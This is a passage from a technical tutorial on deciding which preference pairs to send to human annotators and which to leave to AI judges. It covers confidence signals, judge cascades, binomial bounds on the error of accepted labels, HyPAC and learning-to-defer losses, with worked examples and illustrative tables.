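| Whether the two orders agree | 0.680 | 0.720 |
| Label probability, averaged over both orders | 0.744 | 0.736 |

Averaging helped the smaller judge and did almost nothing for the larger one. It also raised label accuracy slightly, from 77.9% to 79.0% for the Qwen model and from 80.2% to 81.0% for the Llama model. Weaker judges can gain much more. Using a three-option scale that included ties, Wang and colleagues raised the accuracy of the small Llama-3.1-8B on a benchmark from 56.7% to 73.1% by averaging the probabilities from both orders before picking a label, instead of picking a label for each order and combining the two labels. The second call is therefore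 worth paying for even if the developer never uses the confidence score.

### Simulated Annotators

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, proposed imitating a panel of people. Their method, Simulated Annotators, runs the same judge with five different prompts. Each prompt contains five worked examples labelled by one human annotator, and the judge must predict that annotator's choice on the new pair. The method averages the five sets of probabilities, takes the label with the higher average and uses that average as the confidence:

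confidence = the larger of the two averages, where average for a label = (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ + p₅) ÷ 5

If the five prompts give answer A probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.96, the label is A with a confidence of 0.80, the mean. A single prompt could have given a confidence of 0.99.

Jung and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat answers, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries with several human labels per pair. To find out where the improvement came from, they also ran one variant that labeled the worked examples by coin toss and another that gave every example the majority label. The table gives the results with GPT-4-turbo as the judge.

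| Confidence score | AlpacaEval calibration error | AlpacaEval AUROC | TL;DR calibration error | TL;DR AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0.217 | 0.642 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence | 0.215 | 0.550 | 0.194 | 0.548 |
| Five prompts, random labels | 0.113 | 0.705 | 0.079 | 0.734 |
| Five prompts, majority labels | 0.106 | 0.718 | 0.062 | 0.755 |
| Five prompts, one annotator each | 0.095 | 0.723 | 0.039 | 0.755 |

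Simulated Annotators more than halved the calibration error on both datasets. It also raised accuracy slightly, from 72.4% to 73.4% on AlpacaEval and from 76.0% to 78.8% on TL;DR. Weaker judges also improved. For Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, calibration error fell from 0.374 to 0.075, and AUROC rose from 0.457, worse than chance, to 0.632.

On AlpacaEval, prompts with random labels achieved about 85% of the reduction in calibration error and nearly 80% of the AUROC gain that real labels produced. Most of the benefit there seems to come from running the judge five times on varied prompts rather than from information about people's preferences in the examples, which would mean the method's name overstates what it does. On TL;DR, random labels barely improved AUROC, and real labels raised it by only 0.024. Projects with a single label per pair can use majority labels and lose very little.

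Badshah and colleagues later tested Simulated Annotators on two Qwen2.5 judges and got a less favourable result. On all three datasets, the method had a lower calibration error than the label probability but also a lower AUROC. With Qwen2.5-14B on Chatbot Arena, for example, its AUROC was 0.608, compared with 0.697 for the probability from a single call. Their paper promotes a rival method, which is a reason for some caution, but the pattern held in all six comparisons. Depending on the judge, Simulated Annotators may therefore be worse for routing than the label probability, which needs no extra calls.

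The method also multiplies the judge's bill by at least five, since every call includes five worked examples. Jung and colleagues measured the gain in a system that tries cheap judges before GPT-4-turbo and accepts only labels above a confidence cut-off set for 85% agreement with people. The system accepted 60.9% of the pairs with one prompt per judge and 63.2% with five prompts, which cost more than four times as much. More elaborate methods did no better. With Mistral-7B on AlpacaEval, generating 20 written explanations per pair and measuring how much their meanings varied gave an AUROC of 0.572, against 0.632 for Simulated Annotators.

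### Judges that reason before answering

GPT-4-turbo and Mistral-7B are old judges, and developers now often use models that reason at length before they choose. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested eight open-weight judges that wrote out their reasoning, including versions of Llama and Qwen that other researchers trained for judging. The paper compared the judges' stated confidence with two other scores.

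One signal is agreement across ten runs of the judge. Each run produces fresh reasoning, and the share of runs that reach the same label is used as the confidence in that label. Another signal comes from a probe, a small linear model that reads the judge's internal activations at the last token of its output and predicts whether the label is right. Training a probe takes thousands of labelled pairs, but using it adds almost no compute to a single run.

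The table shows the range of calibration errors on human preference data for the six judges with a conventional architecture.

| Confidence score | Lowest calibration error | Highest calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.120 | 0.195 |
| Agreement across ten runs | 0.071 | 0.311 |
| Probe | 0.039 | 0.093 |

Agreement across runs worked well as a measure of confidence for the Qwen judges but badly for the Llama judges. When a judge's reasoning leads to the same label nearly every time, ten runs give a confidence near 1 whether or not the label is right. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, had a calibration error of 0.17 or more with all three methods.

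The probes did worse on RewardBench, an easier benchmark on which most of the judges' labels were right. Their calibration error was between 0.067 and 0.190, while the error for stated confidence was below 0.08 for every judge. A judge that always expresses high confidence looks well calibrated on easy pairs, so a low calibration error on an easy benchmark is weak evidence of good calibration on hard ones. Low calibration error also isn't enough to show that a probe would rank pairs well for a router.

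Developers can't read the activations of closed models, and there is less evidence on these models. Landesberg used GPT-5 to score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100, then checked whether a larger margin between the scores meant the choice was more likely to be correct. The correlation between margin and correctness was close to zero, at 0.063. Part of the reason is that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, and on 99% of the prompts at least two answers tied for the top one. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly, it returned a tie on only 3.9% of pairs and matched the reference on 81.1% of the rest. Direct comparison therefore gives better labels, but a GPT-5 label without a usable probability still gives no indication of its reliability.

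### Task type and the cost of each signal

A router can also use information about the prompt, such as whether it asks for a calculation or an opinion. Developers often know the task type from the source of the prompts, and when they don't, a cheap classifier can predict it.

An AI judge's accuracy can depend on the type of question. In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used gpt-3.5-turbo to label answers to Chinese and English prompts, then had people check 500 randomly chosen pairs from each main category. Excluding ties, the judge was right on 78% of open questions, 56% of mathematics problems and 48% of multiple-choice questions, where guessing would be right about half the time. The judge tended to favour detailed, well-presented answers over correct ones.

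That error carried into training. After a model was trained on these labels, people preferred its answers more often than before, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.58 percentage points. Li and colleagues attributed most of the drop to answers becoming less correct or truthful.

They fixed it without sending those pairs to people. The judge first checked each final answer against a known solution, then compared the reasoning only among the correct answers. Accuracy rose to 80% on mathematics and 82% on multiple choice. Labelling nine answers to one prompt cost ¥0.35 instead of ¥0.32, while three human annotators cost ¥6.3 for a single pair. The two-question prompt for the TikTok comments also cost far less than human labels. Current models are far better at mathematics than gpt-3.5-turbo was, so developers should measure error by task type rather than use these figures to decide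 which types to send to people.

The signals differ a great deal in price.

| Signal | Extra judge calls per pair | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 0 | Output probabilities |
| Stated confidence | 0 or 1 | Nothing |
| Swapped answers | 1 | Output probabilities, for the averaged version |
| Three different judges | 2 | Access to all three |
| Simulated Annotators | 4, with longer prompts | Output probabilities and 25 labelled examples |
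| Ten runs | 9 | Nothing |
| Probe | 0 | Open weights and thousands of labelled pairs |
| Task type | 0 | Enough human labels to measure each type |

In the $2,100 project, money spent on signals reduces the budget for human labels. At a cent per call, running the judge ten times on all 10,000 pairs costs $1,000 and leaves money for 1,100 human labels. Even if all of those labels went to hard pairs, the final error would be 13.35%, compared with 12% for perfect routing with one call per pair. Running the judge a second time with the answers swapped costs only $100 more than one call per pair, and perfect routing would then give an error of 12.15%. On a small project, an expensive signal has to be much better than a cheap one to justify its cost. Once a project has trained a reward model, the gap between its scores for the two answers is another signal that costs almost nothing.

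### Errors that leave the confidence high

Swapping the answers, repeating runs and varying the prompt all measure how much a label changes when the developer changes something that should not matter, so they can miss a consistent bias. In the earlier example of two programs that merge date ranges, one has a hidden fault and neater comments. A judge that favours neat comments may give the faulty program a probability of 0.97 in both answer orders and choose it in ten runs out of ten. The pair then looks like one of the safest in the dataset.

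Adding different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each err on 20% of pairs. If their errors are independent, all three agree on 52% of the pairs, and only 1.5% of those unanimous labels are wrong. Suppose instead that half of each judge's errors fall on the same 10% of pairs, where all three favour the neater answer, and that the rest are independent. The judges then agree on 73% of the pairs, but about 14% of the unanimous labels are wrong.

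AI judges share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised decision models with three language models at marking answers against written criteria. One decision model made 92 errors on HealthBench health questions, and 55.8% of the language models' verdicts there repeated the same wrong answer, compared with 27.5% if their errors had been independent. On 84 errors that a decision model made with high confidence, the median score of the three language models was the same wrong answer 82 times. Combining the three never beat the most accurate single judge, although the researchers picked that judge on the same data, which favours it. These results come from scoring single answers, so the rates for preference pairs may differ, but the cause would be the same if the judges learned similar habits from similar text.

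Task type is a partial exception, because its error rates come from comparing the judge's labels with human labels rather than from the judge's own output. The study of TikTok comments found GPT-5.2's bias on border control through such a comparison. This method works only for groups that the developer has thought to measure, and it doesn't identify which pairs within a group the judge labeled wrongly.

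### Judge error is not human advantage

The allocation rule ranks pairs by human advantage, so even a perfect measure of judge error would not be enough to decide where to spend money. A router that sends the least confident labels to people ranks pairs by judge error instead, so it tends to buy human labels for contested pairs before hard ones.

In real data too, people tend to disagree more on pairs where the judge has low confidence. Jung and colleagues had three to five people label each of 600 Chatbot Arena pairs, then compared the pairs their system accepted with those on which its confidence was too low. On average, 90.2% of annotators sided with the majority on accepted pairs and 81.5% on uncertain ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in how much the answers overlapped or in their relative length. Jung and colleagues present this as evidence that the system abstains for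 good reasons, and it does support using confidence to decide which labels to trust. But human error is also higher on the uncertain pairs, which reduces the benefit of buying human labels for them. If the judge errs on 30% of these pairs and a single annotator errs on 18.5%, the human's error rate is only 11.5 points lower.

The spread of a judge's probabilities is only a weak signal that a pair is contested. Wang and colleagues compared that spread with the spread of human votes on 961 MT-Bench items. The rank correlation was between 0.19 and 0.27 for GPT-4o, where 1 would be a perfect match, and about zero for Llama-3.1-8B choosing directly between two answers. On HelpSteer2, where people rate single answers, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.36 for correctness and 0.24 for helpfulness, but about zero for complexity and verbosity. There was also no correlation on preference pairs from the same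 collection, where the judges had a severe position bias. These results are compatible with the gap that Jung and colleagues found, since a weak correlation across many pairs can still produce a clear difference between two group averages.

Landesberg makes the point formally by separating two properties of a judge. In one, a higher margin means that the choice is more likely to be right. In the other, a higher margin means that a trusted label would improve the outcome less. A judge can have the first property without the second, because the improvement also depends on how much is lost when the choice is wrong:

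expected improvement = chance that the judge is wrong × average loss when it is wrong

On the Chatbot Arena prompts, the margin and the other score-based features explained only about 3% of the variation in the improvement. The analysis assumes the trusted label is always right, and accounting for human error would probably weaken the link further.

Landesberg also proves a limit on what any router can gain over a random choice of pairs:

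gain ≤ (standard deviation of the predicted improvement) × √(b × (1 − b)), where b is the human share

In the $2,100 project, the human advantage has a standard deviation of about 6.7 points across the 10,000 pairs, and humans label 20% of them. Routing can therefore reduce label error by at most 2.7 points, and perfect routing reduces it by 2. If the signal explained only 3% of the variation in human advantage, the limit would fall to about half a point.

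Measuring human advantage separately for each combination of confidence level and task type also divides the calibration set into small groups. With 200 pairs, two confidence levels and three task types, each group has about 33 pairs, too few to tell a 15-point advantage from a 5-point one. A small project can probably use only two or three groups.

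## Setting the cut-off with a guaranteed error rate

A confidence score ranks the pairs, but a router also needs a cut-off, the confidence above which it accepts the AI judge's label. Accepting only the labels above a cut-off is called selective evaluation, and the fraction of pairs above it is the judge's coverage. A developer who wants 90% of the accepted labels to be right can't just set the cut-off at 0.9, because most judges are overconfident. Jung and colleagues instead choose the cut-off using a calibration set, with a method that limits the chance of accepting too many wrong labels.

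### An upper bound on disagreement

The developer first picks two numbers. The target, α, is the largest acceptable share of accepted labels that differ from the human label. The failure chance, δ, is the probability that an unusually lucky calibration set leads to a cut-off that misses the target. With both at 10%, the guarantee is that, in at least 90% of calibration sets, at least 90% of the accepted labels will agree with people:

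P(judge agrees with people, given confidence ≥ cut-off) ≥ 1 − α, with probability at least 1 − δ

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw calibration pairs at random and have people label them. If a pair has several human labels, use the majority.
2. Run the judge on the same pairs and record its labels and confidence scores.
3. For each possible cut-off, count the accepted pairs, n, and the disagreements among them, k. Compute an upper bound on the true disagreement rate from these two counts.
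4. Start at the strictest cut-off, loosen it step by step, and stop before the bound passes the target.

The bound is the highest true rate that could still plausibly have produced so few disagreements:

bound = largest R for which P(k or fewer disagreements in n pairs, if the true rate is R) ≥ δ

The probability comes from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of disagreements when every pair is equally and independently likely to produce one. This calculation is exact, so the bound also holds for small samples.

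If the true disagreement rate is R, the chance of n agreements in a row is (1 − R)^n. Setting this to 0.1 gives R = 1 − 0.1^(1/n), which is 0.0510 for 44 pairs and 0.0499 for 45. A developer therefore needs 45 agreements in a row to certify disagreement below 5% with 90% confidence. With one disagreement, the number of accepted pairs needed rises to 77, and with two it rises to 105. A 10% target takes only 22 agreements in a row, while a 1% target takes 230.

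The table shows a made-up calibration set of 500 pairs, with a target of 10% and a failure chance of 10%.

| Cut-off | Accepted pairs | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 2 | 3.3% | 8.6% |
| 0.90 | 140 | 8 | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| 0.85 | 200 | 15 | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| 0.80 | 280 | 20 | 7.1% | 9.5% |

The procedure stops at 0.90 because the bound at 0.85 is above 10%. The cut-off of 0.80 would pass, but the procedure never tests it. If the procedure could continue past a failure, every cut-off that is really too loose would have a chance to pass by luck, and the total chance of a mistake would exceed 10%. Stopping at the first failure keeps that chance at 10%, because a mistake can then happen only if the first cut-off that is really too loose passes. Stopping early also reduces coverage, here from 56% to 28%.

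The search also has to start at a cut-off that accepts at least 22 pairs, because one that accepts fewer cannot pass at a 10% target even with perfect agreement. The developer can choose this starting point from the confidence scores, before looking at any human labels.

The error guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are inaccurate. A poor score mixes right and wrong labels at every level of confidence, so few cut-offs pass and coverage falls.

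Errors in the calibration set's human labels can also make the cut-off too strict. Suppose the judge and a single annotator each err on 5% of easy pairs, independently. They will disagree on 9.5% of those pairs, so a developer who has only one human label per pair will measure nearly twice the judge's real error and pay for more human labels than the target requires. Labels from a panel avoid most of this problem but cost several times as much.

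### The judge cascade

Jung and colleagues apply the procedure to a cascade, a sequence of increasingly strong and expensive judges. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, labels each pair first. If its confidence is below the cut-off set for it, the pair goes to GPT-3.5-turbo and then, if necessary, to GPT-4-turbo. If no judge is confident enough, the pair gets no label.

The developer sets a separate cut-off for each judge, using only the calibration pairs that the cheaper judges did not accept, and splits the 10% failure chance equally among the three judges. The cascade's disagreement rate is a weighted average of the judges' rates, so it can exceed the target only if at least one judge's rate does, and the chance of that is at most 10%. Splitting the failure chance makes each judge's test stricter. With a 5% target, each judge needs 67 agreements in a row instead of 45.

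The cascade was tested on the TL;DR summaries, with confidence scores from Simulated Annotators, a target of 90% agreement, and a calibration set of 500 pairs. The test was repeated on 1,000 random splits of the data to count how often the accepted labels met the target.

| Method | Coverage | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo labels every pair | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, cut-off fixed at 0.9 | 89.6% | 42.0% |
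| Cascade, cut-offs fixed at 0.9 | 64.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4-turbo, cut-off tuned without a bound | 57.7% | 47.5% |
| Cascade, cut-offs set with the bound | 55.7% | 90.8% |

The cut-off tuned without a bound is the loosest one that kept observed disagreement in the calibration set below 10%. It missed the target about half the time, as expected of a cut-off set right at the limit. The cascade with the bound met the target almost twice as often, and its coverage was only two points lower. GPT-4-turbo still made 43.5% of the accepted judgements, and the two cheaper models made the rest.

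Cascades can sharply cut the cost of AI judging, but the saving is small compared with the cost of having people label the remaining pairs. With a target of 80% agreement on Chatbot Arena, a cascade ending in GPT-4 covered 77.6% of pairs at 21.5% of the cost of using GPT-4 throughout. A cascade of weaker models covered 68.3% at 12.6% of the cost. On 10,000 pairs at one cent per GPT-4 call, the weaker cascade would save about $9 in judge calls but leave 930 more pairs for people to label, which would cost $930 at a dollar each. Jung and colleagues were evaluating models, so they could leave out the uncertain pairs. A dataset builder who sends those pairs to people should usually choose the judges with the highest coverage.

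The stronger stage can be the same model with more information. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) tested this on factual questions, running the judge a second time with web search results when its first verdict was too uncertain. With an error target of 20%, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge settled about 45% of the questions from one set, TriviaQA, without a search. A search could also help on preference pairs whose better answer depends on a checkable fact, but it is unlikely to help with the question about the brother's fiancée.

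When several judges vote together instead of taking turns, a shared cut-off can exclude one of them from almost every vote. Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue*, describe judges whose probabilities spread over very different ranges. For example, a 12-billion-parameter model might need a cut-off only 0.05 above an even split, while an 8-billion-parameter model needs 0.20. If both used 0.20, the larger model would almost never vote. They therefore calibrate each judge separately to find the ratio between the cut-offs, then scale all the cut-offs together until the panel's joint vote meets the target. The scaling is needed because calibrating each judge separately does not guarantee the panel's error rate.

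### HyPAC: two cut-offs and three sources

*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes people in the calculation and routes items using one uncertainty score and two cut-offs. A fast model labels the items with the lowest uncertainty, a slower reasoning model labels those in the middle, and people label the rest. The developer sets an error limit for the whole dataset, and the method searches for the cheapest pair of cut-offs that meets it.

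The error estimate comes from a calibration set in which people label only some of the items. Each item has a known probability p of getting a human label, and an error found on a labelled item counts 1/p times, to stand in for the items that nobody checked:

estimated error = (1 / m) × sum over labelled items of (error ÷ p)

Here m is the number of calibration items, and an error is 1 if the router's label is wrong and 0 otherwise. This method, called importance weighting, would let a developer check uncertain items more often than safe ones without distorting the estimate, but the experiments used p = 0.9 for every item.

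For each pair of cut-offs, the method adds a safety margin to this estimate:

upper bound = estimated error + 1.645 × (standard deviation of the weighted errors) ÷ √m

The figure 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence. Suppose the calibration set has 300 items, people label 270 of them, and 8 of the router's labels are wrong. The estimated error is 3.0% and the upper bound is 4.7%, so this pair of cut-offs passes a 5% limit. With 9 errors, the bound would be 5.1% and the pair would fail. Among the pairs that pass, the method picks the one with the lowest average cost.

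The margin relies on a normal approximation, which is accurate only for large samples. The exact binomial bound for 8 errors in 270 items is 5.3%, which is above the limit. Zeng and colleagues found that in some cases the normal approximation let the error exceed the limit more often than it should. They also tested bounds that hold for any sample size, but the best of those saved less money.

Testing more pairs of cut-offs makes it more likely that one that is too loose will pass by luck. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* also searches over two cut-offs, and its cautious variant divides the allowed failure chance by the number of pairs tried. With 100 values for each cut-off, there are 10,000 pairs, and this correction raises the number of agreements in a row needed for a 10% error target at 95% confidence from 29 to 116.

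Zeng and colleagues argue that HyPAC does not need this correction, because loosening a cut-off can only raise the error. Their proof appears to have a gap. It goes through the pairs of cut-offs from the loosest to the strictest and stops at the first that passes, whereas Jung and colleagues start with the strictest and stop at the first that fails. Starting with the loosest means that each pair that is too loose adds another chance of wrongly accepting one. Neighbouring cut-offs share most of their data, so the true chance of failure is probably not far above the stated 5%, but the proof does not establish this.

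The best-known result comes from MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The fast and slow models were two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. With a 5% error limit, HyPAC cut the cost by 78.51% compared with using human labels for every problem, and its average error was 4.00%. With people and only one of the models, it saved 70.85% or 67.20%, depending on the model. The error varied by about 1.7 points between runs, so perhaps a quarter of the runs had a measured error above 5%. Some of that variation comes from the small test set of 200 problems.

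The researchers measured the saving in generated tokens, the pieces of text that a model writes, rather than in money. They counted each human label as 32,768 tokens, the longest output they allowed. They also counted only the 200 test problems, not the 300 calibration problems, about 270 of which needed human labels. Across all 500 problems, the saving would be roughly 36%. In a project with tens of thousands of items, the calibration labels would barely reduce the saving.

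The slow model alone was right on 96.0% of these problems, so it could have met the 5% limit without people. But 12 errors in 300 problems give an exact upper bound of about 6.4% on the error rate, so a calibration set of that size couldn't have certified it. Some of the human labels therefore served to prove that the error was below 5%, not to reduce it. When both models were weak, HyPAC could cost more than human labels alone. On logic puzzles, where two 8-billion-parameter models were right 13.2% and 34.8% of the time, it cost 20% more.

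Zeng and colleagues also compared HyPAC with a version of Jung and colleagues' cascade that sends its remaining queries to people. On MATH-500, this extended cascade saved 43.38% with an average error of 4.14%, but its savings varied far more between runs than HyPAC's. The comparison is loose because the researchers adjusted the cascade's settings for each dataset to bring its error close to HyPAC's.

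### What survives on preference pairs

HyPAC's benchmarks have answer keys, and the method treats a human label as always correct. That assumption fails on preference pairs, so the calculated error can be far below the real one. The table uses the 10,000 pairs from the earlier $2,100 project, under the assumption that the judge's confidence ranks them perfectly by judge error, so contested pairs go to people first and hard pairs next.

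| Labels accepted from the judge | Human labels | Error among accepted labels | Error if every human label counts as correct | Error against the reference label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 0 | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Easy and hard pairs | 1,000 | 11.7% | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Easy pairs and 2,000 hard pairs | 2,000 | 10% | 8% | 13% |
| Easy pairs only | 4,000 | 5% | 3% | 10% |

Jung and colleagues control the error rate among accepted labels (the middle column). HyPAC controls the error rate over the whole dataset, counting human labels as error-free (the next column). Cheng and colleagues also average over all pairs and count an abstention as no error, so a judge that accepts only 20% of the pairs and gets a quarter of those wrong meets a 5% limit.

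None of these methods controls the last column, which is the error that the trained model will actually see. In the bottom row, the judge's accepted labels are 95% right, but people get 700 of the other 4,000 wrong. The total error is:

dataset error = coverage × error among accepted labels + (1 − coverage) × human error on the remainder

The guarantee covers only the accepted AI labels. Judging whether the human labels were worth buying also requires an estimate of human error on the remaining pairs, which takes several labels per pair.

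HyPAC's proof also assumes that passing an item to a more expensive source never adds errors at any level of uncertainty. On the TikTok comments, GPT-5.2's labels trained classifiers at least as well as a single annotator's labels did, so the assumption can fail even for simple tasks. It probably also fails for contested pairs.

Guarantees on accepted labels have been more thoroughly tested on preference pairs, but coverage was often low. Badshah and colleagues tested SCOPE, their method for setting the cut-off, on 2,000 pairs from each of three datasets, using half for calibration. The table shows coverage at a 10% error target.

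| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 24.6% | 50.4% | 50.2% | 54.3% |
| RewardBench | 59.4% | 89.2% | 98.3% | 93.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 43.0% | 46.6% | 55.1% | 58.3% |

Even the largest judge left 42–46% of the pairs on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena for people. With a 5% target, Llama-3.1-70B covered only 7.2% of MT-Bench and Qwen2.5-7B covered 1.8%. With a 15% target, Llama-3.1-70B covered 79.0%, which would leave about 2,100 of 10,000 pairs for people, slightly more than the $2,100 project can afford. These judges date from 2024, and stronger ones should cover more.

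The researchers also removed every pair that people had marked as a tie, which probably raised coverage. Jung and colleagues tested their cascade on Auto-J, a benchmark that keeps ties and on which GPT-4 agreed with people on only 63.2% of pairs. With a target of 80% agreement, the cascade covered 42.6% of the pairs.

SCOPE's guarantee is also weaker than the one Jung and colleagues give. It uses a simple rule that picks the loosest cut-off for which:

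(disagreements + 1) ÷ accepted pairs ≤ target

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next pair is an error. With 60 accepted pairs and a 10% target, this rule permits five disagreements, while the binomial bound with 90% confidence permits two. The looser rule is valid because it controls the average error over many possible calibration sets. A developer who builds one dataset from one calibration set could still end up well above the target.

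### Starting from a fixed budget

All of these methods start from an error target and then find how many human labels are needed to meet it. A developer with a fixed budget has to work in the opposite direction. The judge labels all the pairs, the developer ranks them by the judge's confidence, and people label as many of the least confident ones as the budget allows. This sets the cut-off without using the calibration labels, so the developer computes the binomial bound only once, at that cut-off, and needs no search or correction for multiple tests.

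In the $2,100 project, the bound is too loose to help. Having five people label each of 200 calibration pairs costs $1,000. The remaining $1,000 pays for 1,000 human labels, and the judge labels about 90% of the other pairs. About 180 of the calibration pairs are above the cut-off, and the judge errs on about 21 of them. That gives an upper bound of 15.4% on its error rate above the cut-off, slightly higher than its 15% error rate on all the pairs.

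### Subgroups

The guaranteed error rate is an average over all accepted pairs, so the rate in a small group can be much higher. Suppose the router accepts 6,000 labels and 480 of them are wrong, an error rate of 8% that meets a 10% target. If 300 of those pairs are about medicines and the judge is wrong on 40% of them, that group has 120 errors, while the other 5,700 labels have an error rate of 6.3%. The router could likewise meet its target despite GPT-5.2's bias on the rare border-control comments.

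A developer can calibrate a separate cut-off for each group that matters, but a random calibration set may contain too few pairs from some groups. With 500 calibration pairs, 60% coverage and the same share of questions about medicines, about 15 of the accepted pairs would be about medicines. Certifying a 10% target takes at least 22 pairs, even with perfect agreement, so the developer would have to buy extra labels for that group. A joint guarantee over ten groups would also require dividing the 10% failure chance between them, and each group would then need at least 44 pairs with no disagreements.

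Like error rates measured by task type, separate cut-offs help only with groups that the developer has thought to check.

### New prompts and new judges

The guarantee also assumes that the calibration pairs come from the same source as the pairs the router will label. A developer can ensure this by drawing the calibration set at random from the pool awaiting labels, as Zeng and colleagues recommend. But preference data often arrive in weekly batches, and the answers in each batch may come from a newer version of the model in training. When that happens, the guarantee for a cut-off calibrated on the first week's pairs does not extend to later weeks.

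Jung and colleagues tested a mild version of this problem. They split Chatbot Arena so that no model with answers in the calibration set appeared in the test set. The method still met its target in more than 90% of runs at every level they tried. With a target of 85% agreement, coverage fell to 55.4%, from 63.2% in the ordinary test. However, the prompts still came from the same website, and the judges did not change.

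Zeng and colleagues ran a harsher test on images because they knew of no suitable text benchmark. They calibrated HyPAC on ordinary photographs, then applied it to increasingly over-bright copies. With a 5% limit, the error stayed between 4.1% and 4.5%, but the saving fell from 40.75% for the mildest change to 20.69% for the most severe. This was probably because the models became less confident on the altered images, so the router sent more of them to people. Such a shift costs more money but does little harm to the labels. It is more dangerous when a shift raises the error but leaves confidence high, as with a batch of neatly commented but faulty programs, because the router keeps accepting the labels.

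Changing the judge also ends the guarantee, even if the pairs stay the same. A new model version or a reworded prompt can shift every confidence score, so the same cut-off of 0.90 may accept different pairs. Developers who use a judge through a provider's API should keep the same model version where they can and recalibrate whenever it changes. An audit sample can show when the error has drifted between calibrations.

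Choosing the judge's prompt with the calibration set causes a similar problem. A developer who tries five prompts on the same 500 pairs and keeps the one with the highest coverage has had five chances to get a good result by luck. The developer should either choose the prompt on separate pairs or run each of the five tests with a fifth of the failure chance, which raises the number of agreements needed in a row from 45 to 77.

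## Training a router on pairs labelled by both people and AI

A learned router is a small model trained to predict which labeller, a person or the AI judge, will be right about a new pair. The developer trains it on doubly labelled pairs, which carry a person's label, the judge's label and a reference label. A confidence cut-off can rank pairs by how likely the judge is to be wrong, but it doesn't estimate whether a person would do better.

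### Learning to defer

Machine-learning researchers study this problem under the name learning to defer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed it as an extension of rejection learning, in which a model may pass on an item at the price of a fixed penalty. Learning to defer replaces the penalty with the error of the person who then has to answer:

rejection learning: loss = model's error if it answers, or a fixed penalty if it passes

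learning to defer: loss = model's error if it answers, or the person's error if it passes

Madras and colleagues give the example of a model that detects skin cancer but does badly on melanomas without pigment. Rejection learning would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its low confidence. They also prove that the objectives of rejection learning and learning to defer are equivalent when the person's loss is the same on every item, so learning to defer can only help when human accuracy varies across items.

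They tested the method on criminal records, predicting whether a defendant would reoffend. They had no good data on real human decisions, so they simulated the person with a second classifier that was given one extra fact about each defendant. In one test, they flipped 30% of its predictions for defendants below the average age, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The deferring model learned to defer to the simulated person on fewer of these younger defendants, and the best combination was more accurate than either alone. A simpler version that used only the model's own score could not adapt in this way, and neither can a cut-off on an AI judge's confidence.

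Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, write the quantity to minimise as a joint error:

joint error = P(machine answers and is wrong) + P(router defers and the person is wrong)

Training can't minimise this error directly, because neural networks learn by following the slope of a loss and this one is flat almost everywhere. Slightly changing the router's score for an item has no effect until the item switches labellers, and then the error jumps. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) gives the same reason for calling the problem computationally intractable for most kinds of model.

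Researchers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more possible answer. The model spreads a total probability of 1 over the real answers and "defer", and the loss for each training item is:

loss = −log P(correct answer) − [1 if the person was right, otherwise 0] × log P(defer)

Suppose A is the correct answer with probability 0.7, B with probability 0.3, and the person is right with probability 0.8. The loss is lowest when the model gives A, B and "defer" probabilities proportional to 0.7, 0.3 and 0.8, which are 39%, 17% and 44%. The item therefore goes to the person, which is the better choice because the person is right with probability 0.8, compared with 0.7 for answering A.

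When training data were scarce, the method was more accurate than a baseline that trained separate networks to estimate the machine's and the expert's confidence and compared the two. With 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten categories, it reached 70.1% accuracy, against 62.3% for the baseline. On 24,783 tweets labelled for hate speech, the two methods did about equally well (92.9% and 92.4% with one of the simulated experts).

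### Two fixed labellers and six pairs

Mozannar and Sontag train the machine and the router together, so the machine can specialise in items that the person finds difficult. Someone who buys labels from an existing AI judge has two fixed labellers and trains only the router. DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues (2025), in *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral*, use a surrogate loss for this case that works with any number of labellers. With two, the router needs a single score s for each pair and sends the pair to a person when s is above zero:

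loss = [person right] × ln(1 + e^(−s)) + [judge right] × ln(1 + e^s)

Each bracket is 1 if that labeller matched the reference label and 0 otherwise. The loss pushes s up when only the person was right and down when only the judge was right. If both were right, it pulls s towards zero, and if both were wrong, the pair has no effect.

The table shows six made-up pairs. The target is +1 if only the person was right, −1 if only the judge was right, and 0 otherwise.

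| Pair | Prompt | Judge's confidence | Reference | Person | Judge | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Code | 0.97 | A | A | B | +1 |
| 2 | Code | 0.90 | B | B | B | 0 |
| 3 | Code | 0.95 | A | A | B | +1 |
| 4 | Chat | 0.70 | B | A | B | −1 |
| 5 | Chat | 0.85 | A | A | A | 0 |
| 6 | Chat | 0.55 | A | B | B | 0 |

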